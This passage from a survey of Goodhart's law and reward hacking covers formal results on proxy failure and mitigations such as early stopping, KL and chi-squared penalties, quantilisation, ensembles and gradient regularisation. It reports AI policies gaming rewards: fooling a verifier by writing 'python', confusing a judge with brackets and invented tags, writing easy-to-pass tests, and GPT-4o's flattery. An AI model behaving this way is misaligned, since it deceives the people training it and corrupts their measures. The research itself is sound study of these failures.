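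Compactness is too strong a condition because it rules out any measure of utility that has a lower bound. For example, the formula 1/(1 + exp(−(x + y))) rescales true value to between 0 and 1. It ranks every state as before, and the optimiser does the same damage, but the compactness condition no longer holds.

Neth proposes two replacements:

- Minimal Balance: in every attainable state with the highest true value, at least one ignored feature is above its minimum.
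- Actual Balance: some ignored feature is above its minimum at the start, and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start.

Optimisation drives ignored features to their minimum, so Minimal Balance implies that optimisation misses the best state, and Actual Balance implies that it ends in a worse state than it started in. In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the optimiser starts. Actual Balance holds if both features start at 3, because the starting state is worth 6 and the best state without beauty is worth only 4.25. It fails if they start at 2, because the starting state is then worth only 4. Changing to a scale from 0 to 1 affects neither condition, since Actual Balance depends only on how states rank and Minimal Balance only on which states are best.

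Neth also defines a loss for each comparison. The ideal proxy loss is the gap in true value between the best state and the one the optimiser reaches, about 2.4 here. Pursuing true value directly would be worthwhile if measuring it cost less than that. The actual proxy loss is the drop in true value from the starting point. It is 1.75 if both features start at 3 and −0.25, a gain, if they start at 2. The four-hour target in hospitals may resemble the second case, because patients gained on balance, although a better measure might have helped them more.

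Actual Balance nearly assumes its conclusion, since it requires the states the optimiser heads for to be worse than the start. Checking it would require judging the true value of states nobody has seen, and people use proxies because true value is hard to judge. The condition still helps identify what to ask about a proxy, such as how good a school would be if it taught nothing outside the test. Neth's results describe where optimisation ends but not how quickly it gets there, and they leave out uncertainty and other people's reactions.

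### Why safe proxies are rare

A proxy might also do harm at some step along the way, wherever optimisation ends. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

J is the total reward a policy earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

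In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two, so the proxy is hackable. If it rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, because the kitchen, the only room left out, is worth no more than either of the rewarded rooms.

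This changes if the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that always cleans only the kitchen with one that has a one-in-ten chance of cleaning the attic each day and otherwise does nothing. The second robot scores higher on the proxy, averaging 0.1 a day against 0, but lower on the true reward, averaging 0.1 against 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the available policies include every small random variation on some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all of them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so for any other pair of rewards, some change in those frequencies will raise one and lower the other. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy, or only policies that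 are almost free of randomness, does not help. With a finite list of policies, however, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists.

These results assume a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. Language models sample their words at random, so almost any reward model for them is likely to be hackable in this sense. But hackability is weak evidence that training will go wrong, because the reversal may involve two policies that training never reaches. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". Under this definition, a robot that could solve climate change but leaves the dishes dirty counts as evidence against a proxy for washing dishes, even though training for clean dishes would be very unlikely to produce that robot.

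In an experiment by Pan and colleagues, optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Zhang's incomplete test suites were also hackable, but training on them did no measurable damage. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition only to the best policy for the current proxy and a reference policy. This requirement is much weaker, and the paper gives conditions under which a proxy can meet it.

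### Where optimisation meets a limit

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measured how often the true reward falls and explained the fall geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction through it. A policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction.

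If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, moving straight along the proxy's direction raises both. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can raise the proxy further only by moving along that face, in a direction that may lower the true reward.

Suppose two numbers, a and b, describe a policy. Neither can be negative, and a + b cannot exceed 10. The true reward is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b, so the directions in which they increase fastest are about 37 degrees apart. Starting from zero, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to increase b twice as fast as a. The policy reaches the limit when a is about 3.3 and b about 6.7, with a true reward of about 13.3. After that, the proxy can rise only if b replaces a, so the policy moves to a = 0 and b = 10, and the true reward falls to 10. With a proxy of 1.2a + b, the angle is only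 about 13 degrees. After reaching the limit, the policy then moves the other way, to a = 10 and b = 0, and the true reward reaches its maximum of 20.

Neth's example works the same way, but with a curved limit instead of a straight one. In both examples, optimising the proxy is safe while there are resources to spare and becomes risky once further gains require a sacrifice. A policy may hit many faces one after another, and each can send it in a harmful direction. The true reward is therefore more likely to fall as optimisation continues, and less likely to fall if the proxy starts out close to it.

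Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They drew pairs of rewards at random and blended each pair to create proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 data points, an effect they call common but not universal. The figure includes declines of any size and depends on how they drew the proxies, so it is not an estimate of how often real systems fail. But it does show that strongly optimising a wrong proxy does not always lead to a decline.

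### The tails of the error

Measurement errors can also cause problems, even when nothing is scarce. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the effect of stricter selection on a proxy that equals the true value plus an error. Further selection stops helping in the weak form of Goodhart's law and does harm in the strong form. If the error is independent of the true value, the outcome depends on the tails of their distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values of each become rare.

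Suppose that half of all candidates have a true value of 1 and the other half 0, and that each candidate's score is their true value plus a random error. The table shows the percentage of candidates scoring above a threshold who have a true value of 1, for three kinds of error. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, the exponential errors have a mean of 1, and the power-law errors exceed any x above 1 with probability 1/x⁴.

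| Threshold | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94 | 73 | 84 |
| 5 | 99 | 73 | 71 |
| 10 | almost 100 | 73 | 60 |

To pass a threshold of 10, a bad candidate needs an error above 10 and a good one needs an error above 9. With normal errors, an error above 10 is thousands of times rarer than one above 9, so nearly everyone who passes is good. With power-law errors, it is only about a third rarer, so a very high score is mostly a sign of luck. The exponential case is an example of the weak form, and the power-law case is an example of the strong form.

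Even with power-law errors, the share of good candidates among those selected never falls below 50%, the share before any selection, because an independent error cannot make selection worse than picking at random. If the true values have thicker tails than the errors, strict selection works very well, because an extreme score probably reflects an exceptional candidate.

Strict selection can therefore do harm even when the overall correlation between proxy and goal is high. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with thick-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. With normally distributed errors, their approximation implies that a correlation of 0.99 is enough to safely select roughly one candidate in 50 billion.

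Results can be much worse if the error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but its tail is thickest for the worst candidates. As the score rises, the candidates who reach it get worse, and their expected true value falls without limit.

They also simulated a recommendation system whose test underestimated how far users' tastes would shift towards what it showed them. Across 100,000 versions, the test score and the true score had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the best test score had a true score of only 986, compared with a highest true score of 56,539. They present the simulation as an illustration, not as evidence about real platforms.

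Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that error and true value are independent. They reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum, and add a benign form, in which the proxy becomes less informative among high scorers but the true value keeps rising. If goal and error are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, the result is always benign. With variances a and b and covariance c, the expected true value at a high score m is approximately

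m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

If a is 4, b is 1 and c is 0, the expected true value is 0.8m. It falls to about 0.71m if c is 1, because the error tends to be large when the true value is large. If c is −1, it rises to m.

The condition on the variances matters because if a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the formula gives −0.25m, so higher scores go with lower true values. But such a proxy is negatively correlated with the goal from the start, so nobody who had checked the correlation would choose it.

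In a second case, the goal's true value follows an exponential distribution, and large errors are more likely when that value is small. The true value then falls towards zero as selection becomes stricter, and it falls faster if the error has a thinner tail, so thinner tails are not always safer. But this is a single constructed example, and like Neth's model, it doesn't include anyone who manipulates the measure.

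*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses the tail theorems to argue that the strong form is the plausible default for general-purpose AI. It also argues that the conditions for better outcomes are narrow and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorems alone do not support the claim that the strong form is the default, because they do not show which kinds of error are common in practice. Karwowski and colleagues found no decline in about four-fifths of their experiments. The claim about the breaking point is more plausible for a new system, but Gao and colleagues could predict the peak true reward for reward models of different sizes once they had measured some of the curves. Those measurements required a gold reward, which developers usually lack.

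### How much a proxy must convey

A very capable system may need a far better proxy than a weak system does. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculated a minimum for how much information about its designer's wishes a safe proxy must contain. They assume a system that knows its environment completely and chooses the policy whose outcomes score highest on its proxy.

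They use two baselines. A system that acts without knowing anything about its environment or its designer's wishes achieves little but rarely does much damage. For example, an untrained robot would simply fall over. A capable system that optimises an arbitrary reward is much more dangerous, since it can rearrange the world to suit that reward. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V somewhere between these two baselines. If the proxy keeps average performance at or above V, then

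information ≥ D(V, W) / p.

W is slightly more than the average result of optimising an arbitrary reward. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V and W. The last term, p, is the highest chance, for any single outcome, that a capable system could produce it by trying. Dividing by p is needed because the designer does not know which good outcomes will turn out to be possible, so the proxy has to identify enough of them for at least one to be attainable.

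If V is 0.5 and W is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, a safe proxy then needs at least 4 million bits, or only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that one safe outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that a proxy might have to cover millions or billions of them. But D grows only with the logarithm of 1/W. Even if W were 1 in 10^100, D would be about 165 bits. For D to reach a terabyte, W would have to be about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Such numbers are not absurd, because an outcome in their model is a complete record of everything the system will observe. They are still illustrations rather than estimates.

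The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences are not independent in this way, and reward models are useful only because they generalise. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with identical rewards, and argue that a group may be no easier to bring about than a single outcome. Their argument holds if the outcomes in a group are all attainable or all unattainable. It seems doubtful for a broad group such as "the power grid keeps running", which a system could achieve in many ways even if most exact sequences of sensor readings were impossible.

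The result concerns fixed objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions leading to them, and it also depends on the system's ability. Marklund and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, even a proxy with very little information can improve on acting in ignorance if the optimisation is weak enough. This agrees with the geometric account, in which the same proxy helps at first and does harm later.

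### One mechanism or several

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) propose a single explanation for Goodhart's law, Campbell's law, the cobra effect and similar phenomena in neuroscience, economics and ecology. They argue that rewarding or selecting by an imperfect proxy always creates pressure that tends to weaken the proxy's link with the goal. They call this weakening "proxy failure" and note that it is often only partial.

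Schools, hospitals and carmakers fit this description well. Each faced rewards or penalties based on an imperfect measure, and each found ways to improve the measure more than the thing it stood for. The failures were also partial, which fits the description. Pupils learned some mathematics, and patients were treated sooner.

Other cases fit less well. The British money equations first failed after the 1971 reform, five years before the government published a money target. They failed mostly because banks had begun to compete for deposits, and nobody was trying to raise M3. Models of mortgage default kept failing after private securitisation had almost stopped, and some then predicted too many defaults. Zhang's experiment had both optimisation pressure and an imperfect proxy, but the test suite's false-positive rate did not rise. A proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant is also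 imperfect, but no amount of optimisation makes it misleading.

Regressional failure is a more basic exception because picking the highest-scoring of 100 responses does not change the relation between score and quality. John and colleagues' claim therefore describes a common tendency better than it describes a single mechanism. The formal results support this, since harm has a different cause in each: scarce resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, thick-tailed errors in El-Mhamdi and Hoang, and a lack of information in Marklund and colleagues.

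The cases also differ in intent. Volkswagen's software existed to deceive a test, and some Chicago teachers changed their pupils' answers. British households that moved money between accounts were not trying to deceive anyone, and neither are most drivers who leave their plug-in hybrids uncharged. Threats and clearer rules greatly reduced cheating by the AI models that Kouremetis tested, but they would not have changed how British depositors behaved, because they can work only on those who know about the measure. Serious damage can also occur without intent, as it did when the policy learned to write "python" instead of doing arithmetic.

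The cases vary even more in how quickly they unfold. The gap between official and real CO2 emissions from European cars widened over about 15 years, which gave researchers time to track it and regulators time to design a new test. Hanoi's officials noticed the tailless rats after about three months. ChatGPT's users noticed its flattery within days, and some reinforcement learning policies began to hack their rewards within 100 training steps. An annual check may be adequate for a school system but would be useless during a training run.

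Finally, it matters whether the party being gamed knows what the other side wants. Education officials know that schools want high scores, and regulators know that carmakers want to pass, so both can plan checks accordingly. Hardt and colleagues' strategic classification depends on such knowledge, because the decision-maker must predict which changes applicants will find worthwhile. Developers, by contrast, often cannot tell beforehand what a model will learn to exploit. For example, the same flaw ruined one version of Qwen but had no effect on another, which never wrote the word that triggered it.

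## Methods that limit how far a proxy is optimised

A developer who cannot predict how a policy will exploit a proxy can still limit how far training optimises it. Keeping teachers' bonuses small follows the same logic in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Each method sacrifices some real improvement for safety, and most of the guarantees depend on something the developer can only estimate, such as how closely the proxy matches the true objective.

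### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop optimising. The developer first chooses an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's. At each step, the developer divides the gain in proxy reward by the distance the policy would move, and stops if the result is below

L × sin(θ),

where L is the gain per unit of distance when the policy moves straight along the proxy's direction.

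Suppose the policy moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, so that it gains L × cos(φ) of proxy reward per unit moved. The true reward's direction may differ from the proxy's by up to θ, so the true reward can fall if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos(φ) < sin(θ). The rule stops at the first step that would lower any possible true reward whose direction is within θ of the proxy's.

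In the earlier example, the true reward was 2a + b, the proxy was a + 2b, and a + b could not exceed 10. L is about 2.24 and the angle is 37 degrees, so the threshold is about 1.34. Once the policy reaches the limit, moving along it raises the proxy by 0.71 per unit. This is below the threshold, so the rule stops optimisation there, and the true reward stays at 13.3 instead of falling to 10.

With the better proxy, 1.2a + b, the threshold is about 0.36 and the gain along the limit is 0.14, so the rule stops at the limit again. But this time the true reward would have kept rising, from about 15.5 to 20, so stopping early loses almost a quarter of the attainable reward.

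Karwowski and colleagues tried the rule in the same small environments where they had measured how often the true reward falls. The rule prevented every decline, but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

If the developer sets θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds. With θ set to 5 degrees in the first example, the threshold would be about 0.2, and the policy would continue until the true reward had fallen to 10. Setting θ too high only makes the rule stop optimisation sooner. Developers could estimate the angle by asking experts to judge the true reward in a sample of cases. They also need to know how often the policy takes each action in each situation, which is hard to estimate in a large environment.

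Neth proposes a looser version that also suits public policy. People optimise the best proxy they can construct, stop if things start getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. They need to know whether true value is rising or falling, but not by how much. OpenAI did roughly this when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days.

Neth acknowledges that even the direction of change can be hard to judge. Effects may be delayed, as in Texas, where the harm to some pupils' earnings appeared only when they were 25. Other causes can hide the proxy's effect, as they did when British inflation fell in the early 1980s despite the missed money targets. With AI, the method also requires a system that lets people switch it off.

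### Penalties on KL divergence

Instead of choosing a moment to stop, developers can make the policy pay for moving away from its starting point. The usual method is to train it to maximise

average proxy reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the proxy scores of the starting policy's responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best policy under this formula then raises the average score by 1/β, at a divergence of 1/(2β²). If β is 0.5, the score rises by 2 and the divergence is 2. Halving β doubles the gain to 4 but quadruples the divergence to 8.

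Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like early stopping. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the strength of the penalty. At the same divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. They left the penalty out of their other experiments and warned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings.

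A policy with a small divergence is not always safe. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy's errors have heavy tails, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a divergence close to zero and almost no gain in true value. A tail is heavy here if extreme errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

Suppose the chance that a response's error exceeds t is 1/t³. A policy could produce a response whose error exceeds t with probability 10/t, and otherwise behave as before. These responses alone add at least 10 to the average proxy reward. The table shows the divergence this policy requires, and the divergence it would require if errors instead followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.

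| t | Share of responses with errors above t | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | about 10 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | about 10 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same proxy reward while producing extreme responses less and less often, and the penalty almost vanishes. The policy's true value hardly changes because nearly all its responses are the same as before. With the exponential tail, the policy cannot avoid the penalty by making the extreme responses rarer.

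Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty raises the expected true value without limit if the errors have light tails and are independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. Light tails are not enough without independence. In one of their examples, the true value is normally distributed and the errors have light tails, but the proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses and noisy for middling ones. Strict selection then favours middling responses that the noise happens to overrate, and the expected true value returns to its starting level.

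To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The models' scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model scored very highly. Using the best result in 1 per cent of responses would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, with a divergence of more than 13.

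The heavy-tail failure therefore seems unlikely for these two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. The theorem also shows that bad policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think Gao's curves fell because the reward models' errors were related to the true value. A KL penalty does not correct such errors, even if their tails are light.

A reward with an upper bound rules out the heavy-tail problem but can create a new error. If a share-trading system's reward stops growing at a profit of $1 million, a profit of $10 million gets no more reward.

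### Penalties on the situations a policy reaches

Skalse and colleagues' definition made almost every proxy hackable because it compared any two policies. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead compares the policy optimised for the proxy with a trusted base policy, such as typical human behaviour. The proxy must have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking then means that the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy.

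In one simulation, a policy controlled a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times, because the two are correlated when people drive normally. But the policy learned to block the slip roads onto a motorway, so traffic on the motorway moved faster while drivers on the slip roads could not move.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the true gain over the base policy:

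true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

Both gains are in standard deviations of the rewards under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy changes the frequency of each combination of situation and action. If p is a combination's frequency under the new policy and q is its frequency under the base policy, χ² is the sum of p²/q over all combinations, minus 1.

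Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. The true gain is at least 0.41 if χ² is 1.25, but this lower limit falls to −0.25 if χ² is 4, so the formula does not rule out a loss. The limit applies only if the new policy keeps to situations and actions that the base policy sometimes produces.

A chi-squared penalty also blocks the strategy that defeats a KL penalty. In the heavy-tail example, raising the probability of an event from one in a billion to one in 100 adds 100,000 to χ². The second version of the example adds 100 million, even though its KL divergence is much smaller.

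A penalty for departing from a base policy can compare either the actions the two policies take or the situations that result. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy's actions, yet the patient's blood sugar can drift far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on situations reflects this change, which barely affects a penalty based on actions.

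The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) in five environments. The tomato robot waters plants on a small grid, and its proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. In the chatbot test, a large reward model supplied the "true" reward.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions |
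|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every policy without a penalty did much worse than its base policy. The chi-squared penalty helped most with insulin, where the KL penalty on actions brought no improvement. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, a penalty on situations and actions is the same as one on actions alone, and switching from KL to chi-squared made little difference. With pandemic restrictions, even the policy trained with the better penalty scored far below the −2.65 achieved by training on the true reward.

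These results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each one at the strength that scored best on the true reward. A developer who could measure the true reward well enough to choose the strength this way would have less need of a proxy.

### Choosing at random from the best options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilisation, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the decisions people normally make. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction f, in proportion to how common each action was in the original distribution.

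Each action in the top fraction f becomes 1/f times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/f times the expected harm under the trusted distribution, whatever the harm is and however badly the proxy measures it.

Suppose that one in a million of a firm's possible trades would cause a market crash costing $1 billion, and the rest are harmless. A trade picked at random from the trusted distribution has an expected harm of $1,000. With f = 0.01, the system picks at random from the most profitable 1% of trades, so the expected harm is at most $100,000. If the trade that causes the crash were the most profitable, a system that maximised profit would choose it every time, causing $1 billion of harm.

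Choosing a smaller fraction brings diminishing benefits. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the average score is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean for the top tenth, 2.67 for the top hundredth and 3.37 for the top thousandth. Each tenfold cut in the fraction multiplies the limit on expected harm by ten but adds less to the average score than the previous cut.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because choosing the best of 100 responses makes any given response at most 100 times as likely as it is under ordinary sampling. The declines in Gao's experiments are consistent with this guarantee, since a hundredfold limit gives little protection if poor responses are already common. If 2 per cent of a firm's usual trades were disastrous, the 1 per cent that scored highest on the proxy could all be disastrous.

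*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Past human decisions could supply one, but they may include few good solutions to a new problem. Quantilisation's guarantee also assumes that nobody changes the distribution in response to the system's choices, as the rat farmers did in Hanoi.

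Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee as well. If a system picks separately from the top hundredth at each of three steps, a harmful sequence could become a million times as likely. Treating the whole sequence as one action keeps the limit at 100 times, but there may be too many sequences to rank. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for a related rule for repeated decisions, assuming a finite number of situations and actions.

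Someone also has to choose how strict the selection should be. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), a quantilising agent uses a threshold set in advance, and the paper leaves open when an agent could adjust it from experience.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Another approach is to distrust high scores when the evidence for them is weak. Coste and colleagues trained several reward models for the same task and combined their scores. Suppose three models score response A at 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0, and response B at 0.4, 2.5 and 4.0. B has the higher average, 2.3 against 1.9. But if only the lowest score counts, A ranks higher, with 1.8 against 0.4. A less strict rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. If the multiple is one half, A still scores about 1.9 and B falls to about 1.2.

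Coste and colleagues found no overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling with either of the cautious rules, even with up to 12,500 responses. Simple averaging still led to overoptimisation when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

Training several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a method that needs less, in which one model produces three scores through separate final layers. In tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this method reached a similar gold reward to using three separate models.

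An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. If each of three models approves 10 per cent of bad responses, independently of the others, all three approve only 0.1 per cent. If they make the same mistakes, for example because they all prefer long answers, all three still approve 10 per cent. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some weaknesses, and as Neth points out, every proxy in a set can fail to measure the same thing.

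Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume the worst in a different way. They consider every possible true reward that has the correlation r with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable one. In standard deviations, the worst possible gain is

r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

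With r at 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² at 1.25, the new formula gives a minimum of 0.5, compared with 0.41 from Laidlaw's formula. The new minimum is higher because the formula calculates the worst case exactly.

Liu and colleagues also found that policies trained with Laidlaw's method still reached some situations that the base policy never did. The guarantee does not apply in those situations. The method estimates χ² with a separate neural network, which Laidlaw and colleagues had not trained enough. With more training of this network, the policies reached such situations much less often in some environments.

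In the same five environments, the worst-case method beat Laidlaw's on worst-case reward and was competitive on true reward. The first result is weaker evidence because the method optimises worst-case reward. In the chatbot test, an ensemble method by Eisenstein and colleagues improved only slightly on the base policy's true reward and had a lower worst-case reward than Liu's method.

A version of Liu's method that is given a list of the features that could affect the reward did best when the list was complete, and did worse when the true reward depended on missing features. Pessimism about the weights of known features offers little protection against the kind of omission that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe.

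### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

The method in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) steers the policy away from places where the proxy changes abruptly, without limiting how far the policy moves. Two responses with nearly the same meaning should be about equally good, so if adding a few brackets greatly raises a response's score, the proxy is probably wrong about one of the two versions.

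Gradient regularisation discourages the policy from climbing steep, narrow peaks in the proxy reward. It subtracts from the reward a multiple of the squared length of the gradient, which measures how fast the average proxy reward changes as training adjusts the policy's parameters. The method estimates the penalty's effect by calculating the gradient twice, once at the current parameters and once a small step away. In one experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but the total time hardly changed because generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

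The table shows results for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. The first row gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference response, and the other two give accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Task and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
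| Mathematics with a language-model judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Mathematics with an answer matcher, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The gain was largest with a judge that the policy could fool. Trained without a penalty, a smaller model learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The gradient grew as the model began to do this, so its size might serve as a warning sign. The smaller model's accuracy, averaged over three runs, was 20.7 per cent without a penalty, 24.2 with a KL penalty and 41.0 with gradient regularisation. The result for general instructions is less independent, because GPT-4.1 Nano also supplied the preferences used to train the reward model.

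A related technique keeps the KL penalty but periodically resets its reference point from the starting policy to the current one. This raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter summarising model from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent. Weakening an ordinary KL penalty did not have the same effect, so the benefit did not come only from letting the policy move further. However, resets did not improve a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

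Gradient regularisation could fail if the proxy is wrong over a wide, flat region. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not observe it. The verifier that accepted any response containing "python" may be an example, since changing the rest of the response would not affect its reward. The supporting theory also assumes that small changes in a response cause only small changes in its true value. This assumption can fail in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

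### Use in large models

Of these methods, only the KL penalty has long been used to train large language models, and developers now use it less consistently. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models, dropped it in 2025 for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the developers of Kimi kept it to make training more stable. Removing the penalty speeds up training and lets the policy move further from its starting point, but also makes it easier for the policy to exploit a flawed judge.

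The other methods were tested on much smaller systems. Karwowski and colleagues tested early stopping in artificial environments with at most a few hundred situations, and the case for quantilisation is mostly theoretical. Liu's chatbot test used a proxy with 70 million parameters, and the largest policy trained with gradient regularisation had 3 billion. A more capable policy might find flaws in the proxy that these small ones missed, so these results are only modest evidence that the methods would work on current models.

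*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses doubt that the benefits of limiting the amount of optimisation will outweigh the drawbacks, because doing so restricts both useful and harmful planning. The rewards lost through early stopping support this concern. Gradient regularisation improved performance in most of its tests, but it is only a partial counterexample because it restricts the kind of solution a policy finds rather than the amount of optimisation.

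The same paper is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an agent plans. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then the program itself. If training rewards the first step for the program's eventual success, the agent may learn to write tests that are easy to pass. Rewarding that step only for how good the tests look at the time removes this incentive. Farquhar and colleagues found that using approval of each step as the reward in this way can prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. It does not stop an agent from fooling whoever approves a single step.

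## Methods that improve the feedback

Limiting optimisation leaves the proxy's errors in place. Developers can also try to remove them by correcting rewards for a known error rate, adding tests or judges, auditing some responses, or penalising cheating. These methods can work well against random errors and known flaws, but they are less reliable once a policy can learn to cause errors or hide them.

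### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose a verifier makes random errors, with a false-positive rate of p and a false-negative rate of q. A developer can replace its reward, r, with

corrected reward = (r − p) / (1 − p − q).

A correct response earns 1 − q on average and a wrong one earns p. The correction changes these averages to 1 and 0, which are the true rewards, so it is unbiased.

If the verifier accepts 10 per cent of wrong responses (p = 0.1) and rejects 20 per cent of correct ones (q = 0.2), an accepted response gets a corrected reward of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. The reward then averages 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. Individual rewards become much noisier as the verifier gets worse. If p and q are both 0.4, the corrected rewards are 3 and −2, and a correct response gets −2 two times in five.

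Developers have to apply the correction after GRPO compares the responses in a group. If they apply it earlier, the comparison cancels any constant that the correction subtracted or divided by, so the correction has no effect.

Gupta and Joshi review several trials. One used a variant that needs only the verifier's false-negative rate. The researchers estimated this rate during training by sending about a tenth of rejected answers to a small second verifier. When the main verifier wrongly rejected certain formats, the variant raised the policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2. Gains with real verifiers were smaller, at 1.2 to 2.8 points over an ordinary answer matcher. In another trial, mathematics scores rose by up to 6.7 points with reward models whose error rates researchers had estimated from labelled examples.

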